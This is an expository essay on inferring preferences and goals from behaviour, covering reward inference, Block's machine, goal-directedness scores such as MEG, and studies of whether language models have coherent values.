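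Their remedy was to prefer a reward function under which the observed behaviour scores much higher than the next-best alternative, and to penalise large rewards. This gives a usable answer, but the agent's behaviour doesn't justify the preference for a wide margin. Someone who always chooses coffee over tea may like coffee only slightly better.

More observations can remove some of the ambiguity. If a woman always walks to work, she may enjoy walking or want to save the bus fare, and we can find out which by watching what she does when the bus is free. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished this kind of ambiguity from harmless differences of scale, and showed that it disappears if we observe the agent's optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments.

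All of this assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann examine what we can infer without that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation must work out both parts from that behaviour.

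Behaviour alone does not restrict the reward function at all. For any reward function and any behaviour, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner may ignore its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that we can't infer what ought to be from what is. The practical danger is that a machine might serve the wrong reward function. Whatever the machine does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half as much as the worst possible behaviour could.

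### The perfect minimiser

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that the usual response to such a result, preferring the simplest explanation, does not help. The response is appealing because a planner that ignores the reward function and contains a separate instruction for every situation seems like a poor explanation.

Franz goes out for coffee when the office has none and stays in when it has a coffee machine. Shah's construction gives us a reward function R for him:

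| Situation | What Franz does | Reward for going out | Reward for staying in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office has no coffee | Goes out | 1 | 0 |
| The office has a coffee machine | Stays in | 0 | 1 |

Three descriptions of Franz then fit everything he does:

- He has the reward function R and always picks the act with the highest reward.
- He has the opposite reward function, which gives −1 to what he does and 0 to the alternative, and always picks the act with the lowest reward.
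- He has a reward of zero for everything, and a fixed planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward.

We can therefore describe Franz as always getting exactly what he wants, always doing what he likes least, or wanting nothing at all. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of each description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for Franz's behaviour is 10,000 bits long. We can recover his behaviour from any description that fits by running its planner on its reward function, so no such description can be much shorter than that. But each of the three descriptions needs only that program and a few extra lines. The perfect maximiser, for example, needs a line that returns 1 when an act matches Franz's behaviour and a short search for the act with the highest number. All three are therefore among the shortest descriptions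 that fit his behaviour.

A more realistic description of Franz, in which he wants coffee and has some ordinary human failings, also has an opposite. We can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before using them. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is only two minus signs longer. A preference for simplicity therefore gives us almost no reason to think that Franz likes coffee rather than that he hates it and consistently acts against his own desires.

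Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they do not prove, that the realistic description is longer than the three degenerate ones, because it has to specify exactly how irrational Franz is. In one experiment, for instance, having people think about the last digits of their social security number changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include such details for every bias. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that a "reasonable" description contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

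These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the realistic description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to reasonable languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Lewis noticed a similar problem in his theory of laws of nature, where a theorist can make any theory simple by inventing one word for everything it says. He proposed comparing theories only in a vocabulary of natural properties. That restriction would not rule out the perfect minimiser, because disliking something is no less natural than liking it.

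Armstrong and Mindermann consider other ways to defend simplicity as the criterion. One is to count the time a program takes as well as its length. This would count against the perfect maximiser, which has to work out Franz's behaviour once for every act it compares. But a planner can recognise a reward function of this special form and skip the comparison. Another is to require that the planner and the reward function be about equally complex, which excludes all three descriptions of Franz. But a theorist can use the zero-reward description in some situations and the perfect maximiser in others, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

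### Assumptions that recover a reward

An observer can infer a reward function from someone's choices by assuming something about how the person chooses. A popular assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value. If someone chooses coffee over tea three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, so coffee is worth ln 3, or about 1.1 units, more than tea. If we instead assumed that the person tends to choose worse options, the same choices would make coffee worth 1.1 units less than tea, so the choices alone don't show which drink the person values more.

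Noisy rationality fits various datasets better than perfect rationality does. But it treats mistakes as random, so someone who repeats the same mistake will seem to want its results. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore allowed for specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and overvaluing immediate rewards, and inferred a person's biases and preferences together. Another approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first attempt, starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of an agent that makes systematic errors.

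Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions, since they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely. They point out that people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

Lewis's principles are assumptions of this kind. The Rationalization Principle excludes a Franz who always does what he likes least and a Franz who wants nothing, but it doesn't exclude the perfect maximiser of R, because he is entirely rational. We need Charity to exclude him, because wanting coffee is more reasonable and natural than wanting to do whatever one in fact does.

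### Alice's two programs

Observers who can look inside an agent have another kind of evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and must decide whether to call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold and lose what she has already staked. Only a pair of tens could beat her hand, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money, or she may want Bob himself and hope to flatter him by letting him win. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this situation.

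Suppose we find that Alice is running one of two programs. The program for money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The program for love estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call, but Alice wants money if she is running the first and love if she is running the second.

The programs also show what it means for a value to work separately from beliefs. Suppose Alice sees that Bob has the two tens. If we set her estimated chance of winning to zero and change nothing else in either program, the program for money folds and the program for love still calls. In each program, one part represents what Alice thinks will happen and another determines what she does about it. On the causal-role criterion, an agent has a certain value only if it has a state that works like this second part, combining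 with the agent's beliefs to produce choices and guiding new choices when those beliefs change.

Armstrong and Mindermann caution that we can read Alice's preferences from her program only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. The states of a human brain have no such names, so an observer has to find out what each one represents.

### Block's machine

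We could know how an agent would behave in every situation and still not know whether it has such states. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Only finitely many conversations of that length are possible. A large team of programmers lists all the ones in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with its next line.

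Nobody could build this machine in practice, because even if the judge had only ten remarks to choose from at each of twenty turns, the programmers would have to provide for 10²⁰ conversations. But it is possible in principle, and it would respond sensibly to anything the judge might say. Block thought that it still has "the intelligence of a toaster". He also argued that programmers could in principle extend the method to a robot's whole behaviour, because an intelligent being could have senses that register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time.

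Suppose Bertha wants to move to the coast because she thinks sea air is good for her lungs. If the judge persuades her that it harms them, she will change her mind about moving, and probably also about her next holiday and the advice she gives her sister. One desire for good health combines with one new belief to produce all these changes. The machine would type the same answers, but each of them was already on the list. If the programmers had made a mistake in one answer, the others would have stayed the same.

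By the causal-role criterion, therefore, Bertha wants to be healthy and the machine does not, although a judge could never tell them apart. A fixed planner with zero reward is an absurd description of Bertha but seems exactly right for the machine.

Block claims only that some ways of producing behaviour are incompatible with intelligence, not that a mind must work like a human one. He thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information very differently. He compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The grandmasters thought of the man's brilliant moves, and likewise, if the machine types a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. A machine that had learned to solve problems for itself would be different, even though people had built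 it.

### Replies to Block

*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, so we don't need to look at how it processes information. Block had considered one difference in behaviour, that the machine couldn't discuss events after the programmers finished their list. He answered that a person can be intelligent without knowing the news, and that the programmers could imitate someone who has spent 25 years on a desert island.

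Block expected his argument to trouble functionalists. According to him, they often say they would still think their best friend intelligent if they discovered that the friend had very strange inner workings, because inner differences that don't affect behaviour are irrelevant. Block's machine is a counterexample to that claim, but functionalists don't have to make it. They can say that the machine lacks desires because none of its states has the causal role of a desire. Lewis can say this too, since his physical facts about Karl include what causes what, and he held that a state counts as an intention to raise one's hand only if it typically causes the hand to go up.

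An interpretationist, who holds that to have beliefs and desires is to fit a certain pattern, can resist the causal-role criterion itself. Dennett argues that a pattern in behaviour need not correspond to any similar structure inside the agent. He illustrates this with more pictures of black and white bars. To make them, he scattered dots more densely in some areas than in others, then repeatedly chose a small group of neighbouring dots and gave them all the colour of the majority. Sharp edges gradually appeared, although no step specified where they should be. Similarly, a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics although the bird does not represent them anywhere.

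Dennett denies that this leaves beliefs with no causal role. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take the sign to mean explains the difference better than its colour or lettering does. He thinks anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a real cause.

By Dennett's test, Bertha's desire for good health also seems to be a real pattern in what the machine types, because a short description of her beliefs and desires would replace an enormous list. An interpretationist could conclude that the machine has the desire, or could say that the pattern is really in the programmers' work. The causal-role criterion gives a clearer reason to deny that the machine has the desire. It allows Bertha's desire to be spread over many parts of her brain rather than written there as a sentence about health, as long as it persists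 when her beliefs change and combines with the new ones.

All three accounts of Nora's promises predict that she will refuse to break one promise to prevent fewer than ten breaches by others. Dennett could say that each account describes a real pattern and that nothing deeper makes one of them true. On the causal-role criterion, which account is true depends on what happens in Nora when she learns that her breach would prevent eight breaches by others rather than five. If she gives every breach a value, the value she puts on keeping her promise falls from −5 to −8, although she still refuses. If she follows the two duties, no such quantity changes, because she only needs to know that the number of breaches is below ten.

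## Can the explanatory value of a goal be measured?

Dennett holds that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how much this helps, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The score measures how much better we predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

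### Scoring a mouse

In their main example, a mouse smells whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right, each equally likely, and then walks one way or the other. Suppose it walks towards the cheese 90% of the time. We can score the hypothesis that it wants cheese in four steps:

1. Choose a utility function. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of 0.
2. For each possible success rate, find the least committal prediction of a mouse that pursues this goal with that much success. A mouse could succeed 90% of the time by always finding cheese on the left and finding it 80% of the time on the right. But nothing in the hypothesis favours either side, so we predict a 0.9 chance of walking towards the cheese wherever it is. Of all the policies (rules for choosing actions) with this success rate, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it is the most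 random.
3. Keep whichever of these predictions best fits what the mouse does. Here it is the one with a success rate of 90%.
4. Subtract the fit of a uniform guess, which gives each direction a probability of 1/2.

The fit of a prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the mouse took. For the goal of getting cheese, this is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325,

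and for the uniform guess it is ln 1/2 = −0.693. The mouse therefore scores 0.368, or about 0.37 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Over 20 choices this adds up to about 7.4 nats, which typically raises the odds that the mouse is after the cheese rather than walking at random by a factor of about 1,600. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always succeeds scores 0.69, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

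For any number of decisions, the formula is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, and Π_U contains the most random policy for each level of expected utility the system could achieve. The sum runs over all decisions D, Pa_D is the information available at each decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of available actions. E_π is the average over the system's behavior under π.

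In a single choice, the least committal prediction makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). Researchers assume this same noisy rationality when they infer rewards. β sets how reliably the system picks the better action. For the 90% mouse, β is ln 9, or about 2.2. If we doubled every utility, the best-fitting β would halve and the score would stay the same.

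Multiplying every utility by −1 doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that walks away from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score reflects how unlikely it is that the system's success or failure was an accident. They suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than random.

### Which goals to allow

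A constant utility function scores 0. Every policy has the same expected utility under it, so the most random policy is the uniform guess. A goal that the system's actions can't affect scores 0 for the same reason.

When we don't know what a system's goal might be, we can score every utility function in some class and keep the highest score. The result then depends on the class. Consider the four ways the mouse can behave without any randomness:

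| What the mouse does | Highest score if utility depends only on getting the cheese | Highest score if utility can depend on where the cheese is and which way the mouse walks |
|---|---|---|
| Walks towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Walks away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always walks left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always walks right | 0 | 0.69 |

The mouse that always walks left gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would. But if utility can depend on the mouse's own actions, we can assign 1 to walking left and 0 to walking right, as in Shah's construction, and predict the mouse perfectly. Any deterministic policy can be given the maximum goal-directedness this way. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider only utility functions over variables other than the system's own actions, such as its position on a grid. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.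 By their reasoning, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little, because the text consists of its actions.

Even after excluding actions, we still have to judge which variables utility can depend on. If it can depend on where the mouse ends up, the mouse that always walks left scores 0.69 again. That may be correct, since the mouse might like being on the left. But if the class of utility functions is too narrow, we may miss a goal, so a low score shows only a lack of evidence for a goal in the variables we chose.

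In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) meet the same difficulty when they ask whether a group of agents forms a single agent. In their framework, something counts as an agent with a given utility function if it responds to every situation in a way that maximises that function. If we allow any utility function, everything counts as an agent, because any behaviour maximises a constant function. They note that this leads to no informative predictions. They call an agent non-trivial if its behaviour differs between at least two situations. But a system that changed its behaviour arbitrarily would still meet this condition with a constant function, so we also have to restrict the utility functions.

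Their simulation shows that when the form of the utility function is restricted, describing a country as an agent can fail. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total vote on how much to pollute. The high-level model treats each country as an agent whose utility rises with its own pollution up to a point and falls with the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and compared the model's predictions of the new pollution levels with a prediction of no change. The model's error was 88.6% smaller when each country used median voting, and 95.0% smaller with a voting system that charges citizens for the effect of their votes on others. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model's error was 9.3% larger.

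### Skill and random moves

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a simulated agent that crosses a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent gets a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on a row of cliff squares and −1 anywhere else, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. The researchers took the best policy for this reward and replaced a share of its moves with random ones. They scored the result both for the actual reward and for the best function of the agent's position that a neural network could find:

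| Share of random moves | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found for any function of position |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The scores can exceed 0.69 because they add up over many moves. They fall towards 0 as the agent becomes more random, as they should. More surprisingly, the actual reward scores only 2.4 when nine moves in ten follow the best policy for it. One reason may be that MEG's predictions give serious mistakes a lower probability than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, a system can score low because its errors don't fit those predictions, even though it pursues the goal fairly well.

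### Agents and devices

A uniform guess is a weak rival. We can predict a falling stone much better than chance by supposing that it wants to reach the ground, but Newton's laws predict it better still. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore compare two kinds of description. A device follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent chooses whatever serves some utility function. If both hypotheses start with a probability of 1/2, Bayes' rule gives

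P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent and D is its probability if the system is a device. Each is an average over many possible agents or devices.

In their experiments, a triangle moves around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on what is in front of it and which way it last moved, which still allows hundreds of trillions of different rules. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. The researchers made the triangle follow various paths and calculated −ln D and −ln A, for which lower numbers mean better predictions:

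| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 0.92 |

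For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the odds about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. A clumsy route can also be evidence of a goal, since the blue balloon was hard to reach.

As with MEG, the answers depend on which agents we consider. The triangle that changed direction counts as an agent only because the researchers allowed agents to switch goals. For an agent with one fixed goal, the figure would have been 92.1, and the device would have been the preferred explanation. The four goals also did not include avoiding walls, so the comparison did not test whether the triangle that turns at walls has that goal.

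The researchers also describe an ideal version of the test that covers every possible computer program and favours shorter ones. In that version, a device's program can contain a general planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however long we watch it. Counting the time a program takes would restore the difference between agents and devices, but it might make everything look like an agent, because planning time would not count against the agent hypothesis. They suggest a heavier penalty on complicated utility functions to compensate. They call their definition of agency relative because the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power.

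Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, weight goals by how often they would come up at random. Their score for a policy π is a ratio such as

G(π) = P(π | random goal) / P(π | random policy).

The score for a policy π is a ratio. The numerator is the probability of getting π by drawing a reward function at random and then finding a near-optimal policy for it. The denominator is the probability of drawing π directly from all policies. A classifier learns to estimate the ratio from examples of both kinds. If it gives a probability of 0.9 that a policy came from a goal, and the two kinds are equally common, the policy scores 9. In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful clue was whether a policy tended to stay in place. Policies with goals did so less often. The score shows whether a policy looks goal-directed but doesn't identify the goal.

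Another version compares goals that reward only a few states with goals that reward many, because reaching a rare reward should take more foresight. Xu and Rivera tried something similar by training copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on one random token in each text. A classifier that had learned to tell the two groups apart by their internal activity also worked on copies trained with different maths problems, which is good evidence that it detected how sparse the feedback was. It is less clear that it detected goals, because sparse feedback on text may not produce foresight in the way that a distant reward does.

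### Changing what actions do

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as something trying to stop it would, but the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that a test which considers only what a system actually does might classify the rock as an agent. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

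They also use a mouse, but this one stands on ice and doesn't know where the cheese is. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse slides the opposite way from its choice 25% of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Suppose two such mice have always chosen right. One wants the cheese, and the other merely has a habit of going right. Their past behaviour is identical, and both score 0.69 on MEG for the goal of getting cheese. To distinguish them, we change the situation and give both mice enough trials to learn about the change:

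| Situation | Chance of cheese from choosing right | Chance of cheese from choosing left | The mouse that wants cheese | The mouse with the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right | Right |
| Cheese is on the right only 10% of the time | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left | Right |
| Mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left | Right |

If we use one value of β to predict equal numbers of choices from the original situation and one of the changed situations, the mouse that wants cheese still scores 0.69 per choice and the mouse with the habit scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying MEG to interventions like these but leave that for future work.

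Interventions can also distinguish ends from means. The mouse that wants cheese responds to a change in the ice because the ice affects where it ends up. If we intervened so that its position no longer affected whether it got cheese, it would stop responding to the ice. By Kenton and colleagues' test, it therefore wants to be on a certain square only as a means to getting the cheese.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two related tests that psychologists use on animals. In contingency degradation, an animal learns to press a lever for food and then starts getting the food whether or not it presses. If it presses less, it has learned what the lever does. In devaluation, the experimenters make the reward less attractive, such as by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training had 45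 minutes with a flavoured drink before a lever test. They pressed less often when the drink was the flavour they had earned by pressing than when it was another flavour. A mouse that pressed just as often after either drink would be acting from habit.

A lack of change in behaviour after an intervention is weaker evidence, because the intervention may have failed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that goal-directed actions can look like habits if the reward is not devalued enough. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that even a test in which responding prevented the reward did not reveal when people had formed a habit.

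*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which had to find its way through a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. So it mostly treated the key as a means to reaching the goal, but not entirely, and the runs with the door did not reveal this.

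The result of such a test also depends on what we count as the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so according to Kenton and colleagues, the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most policies that a computer learns by trial and error and then stops updating.

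They prove that the right set of experiments correctly identifies a system's decisions and the variables it values. The proof assumes that we can carry out all the necessary interventions and that every agent responds to them optimally. A mouse that wants cheese but can't work out what the ice does would fail the test. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this kind of problem by measuring a system's relevant abilities separately, such as how well it can judge the height of a block before it has to build a tower. A system scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if those abilities are limited, and 0 if it does no better than random.

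### Predicting with the wrong goal

In another experiment with the cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size:

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Highest score found for any function of position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They argue that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, because more policies would succeed. The scores for the actual reward mostly fit this argument, though they rise slightly at the end. With one square, the neural network found a function that scored slightly lower than the actual reward, presumably because its search guarantees only a lower bound on the highest score.

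With four squares, the function the network found scored almost twice as high as the reward the researchers had used to compute the policy. The agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal, so we predict it better if we suppose it wants to reach only those squares. If the best predictor were always the system's own goal, we would have to say that this agent doesn't care about the other squares. We could test whether it does by walling off the nearest squares and letting the agent plan again. An agent with the original reward would go to the remaining squares.

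MEG also tends to favour means over ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect next week only through how things stand tomorrow, the agent scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. Adding a minus sign for results worse than random also doesn't distinguish a mouse that likes cheese from Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect minimiser, which hates cheese but gets it because it acts against its own preferences.

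Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that these scores show only how well a system fits the model someone used to describe it, not an objective property of the system. Their example is a mouse in a maze, which might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and might or might not still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. Each description is a different goal, but in a simple maze they all predict the same path. They also point out that when two mice compete for the cheese, predicting one of them requires a model of what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of many agents, although they accept that the scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*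 (2025) similarly concludes that whether something is an agent depends on the principle we use to decide which goals are meaningful.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections is less convincing. If there is no cheese in the maze, every mouse scores 0 for the goal of getting it, and they take this to mean that all behaviour is then equally directed towards cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and we can't learn whether a mouse wants cheese by watching it in a maze that has none.

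Scores can depend on a chosen class of goals and still reveal something about the system, because once the class is chosen, the system's behaviour determines the score, which can be low. The countries ruled by random citizens, for example, did not fit the model, although the researchers used the same kind of utility function for them as for the others. Stronger conclusions need more than past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in new environments from its behaviour alone, even assuming that an internal model of the world guides what it does.

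Looking inside the system might help, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this too. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then used classifiers to try to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, though they acknowledge that the classifiers might be at fault. Arghal and colleagues had more success with the activity inside a running language model. From it they could recover roughly where the model placed itself and the goal on the grid, and some of its planned moves. This is evidence about the model's beliefs and plans, but to meet the causal-role criterion, they would also have to find a state that combines with those beliefs to produce new choices when the beliefs change.

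Rajcic and Søgaard argue that even this might not be enough, because a goal can depend partly on the outside world. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. We could offer it white cheese and yellow wax. If it goes for the wax, the goal of finding yellow things predicts its choice better than the goal of finding cheese, but the mouse may still want cheese and have mistaken the wax for it. If it ignores wax after tasting some, it probably made a mistake, but if it keeps collecting wax, we have reason to think it wanted yellow things all along.

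## What evidence is there that language models have values?

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to behave as assistants. We can give a language model a choice in words, whereas we can only learn what a mouse wants by watching it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models long series of such choices and concluded that the larger ones have value systems. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the research, describes the models in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48* as "optimizing for internally learned values".

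### Fitting utilities to paired choices

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and some AI systems gaining citizenship in Japan. They showed the model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the outcomes and asked again, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

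They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that an outcome's utility varies around an average each time the question comes up. If outcome x has an average utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1/2, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit the recorded answers.

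This search returns a best fit whatever the answers are, so the existence of fitted utilities is a cheap representation. But several of the other findings could have come out differently:

| Finding in the larger models | Does the method guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| Every outcome has a utility | Yes, because the search assigns one whatever the answers are |
| The model expresses a preference between any two outcomes | Partly. It has to answer "A" or "B", but its answers could vary from one repetition to the next |
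| Fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes form a circle | No. Random answers would form a circle in a quarter of triples |
| The utilities predict the model's preferences accurately | No. Erratic answers would fit badly |
| The utility of a lottery is close to its expected utility | No |
| In free answers, the model names its highest-utility option over 60% of the time | No |

The fit improved steadily with scale, and circular preferences became rarer as models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses lotteries to determine how far apart the utilities of two outcomes are, whereas a Thurstonian fit uses how consistently the model chooses one outcome over the other. The two methods could have disagreed, but they agreed more closely in larger models.

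However, a program that always chose the longer description would never make circular choices, and the number of letters would be a utility function that predicted all its choices. Few circular choices and a good fit therefore show only that some stable feature of the outcomes determines the answers. Mazeika and colleagues have evidence that this feature isn't superficial. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked the outcomes similarly in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software logs. But the stable feature could still be the model's estimate of which outcome most people would call better.

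The researchers also trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, to predict an outcome's utility from the activity it produced when presented alone. In the largest models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The network must contain some trace of the ranking, because it produces the answers, but a weighted sum computed for one outcome at a time might not have recovered it. The probe results are consistent with either a desire for an outcome or a belief that people approve of it.

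### Order, wording and forced choice

Some models gave the same letter whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the models have to choose. As evidence, they show that utilities predict choices much better when they average the two orders. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models were biased towards one letter. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and being option A adds 0.3 to either one. The model will choose A in both orders, and averaging will hide its slight preference for the outcome with the higher utility.

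Their most striking result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate such rates, they fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a·ln N + b

to the utility of saving N lives in each country. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries, and b is 1.15 higher for one of them. Ten lives in the other country are then worth one life there, because 0.5 × ln 10 is about 1.15. With the same gap, the rate would be about three to one if a were 1, and about 100,000 to one if a were 0.1. So if a model pays little attention to the number of lives, even a small preference between countries will look like an enormous difference in how it values people.

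Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* don't replicate when the model can say it is indifferent. They also gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. Individual answers can shift a good deal while the overall order stays much the same, so this is consistent with the stable rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found, but it is a good reason to distrust small differences between countries.

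Researchers disagree about how forced choice affects models' answers. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a test of models' cultural values, reviews the findings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers became nearly random after they corrected for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural differences became stronger when models could answer freely, while Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers in both formats.

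### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) start from the objection from cheap representation, citing Isaacs. They test whether a model's preferences extend to new versions of the same outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Its preferences are circular if it prefers A to B, B to the improved A, and the improved A to the original A.

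Researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making 100 "ladders" of seven steps. They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed the test for a ladder and a statement if it never chose a better version over the statement less often than a worse one. Across 16 set-ups, models passed 59.5% of these tests on average. The models could usually tell which version was better, since they chose the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time.

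The pass rate did not rise consistently with the size of the model, and the effect of letting a model reason before answering varied:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
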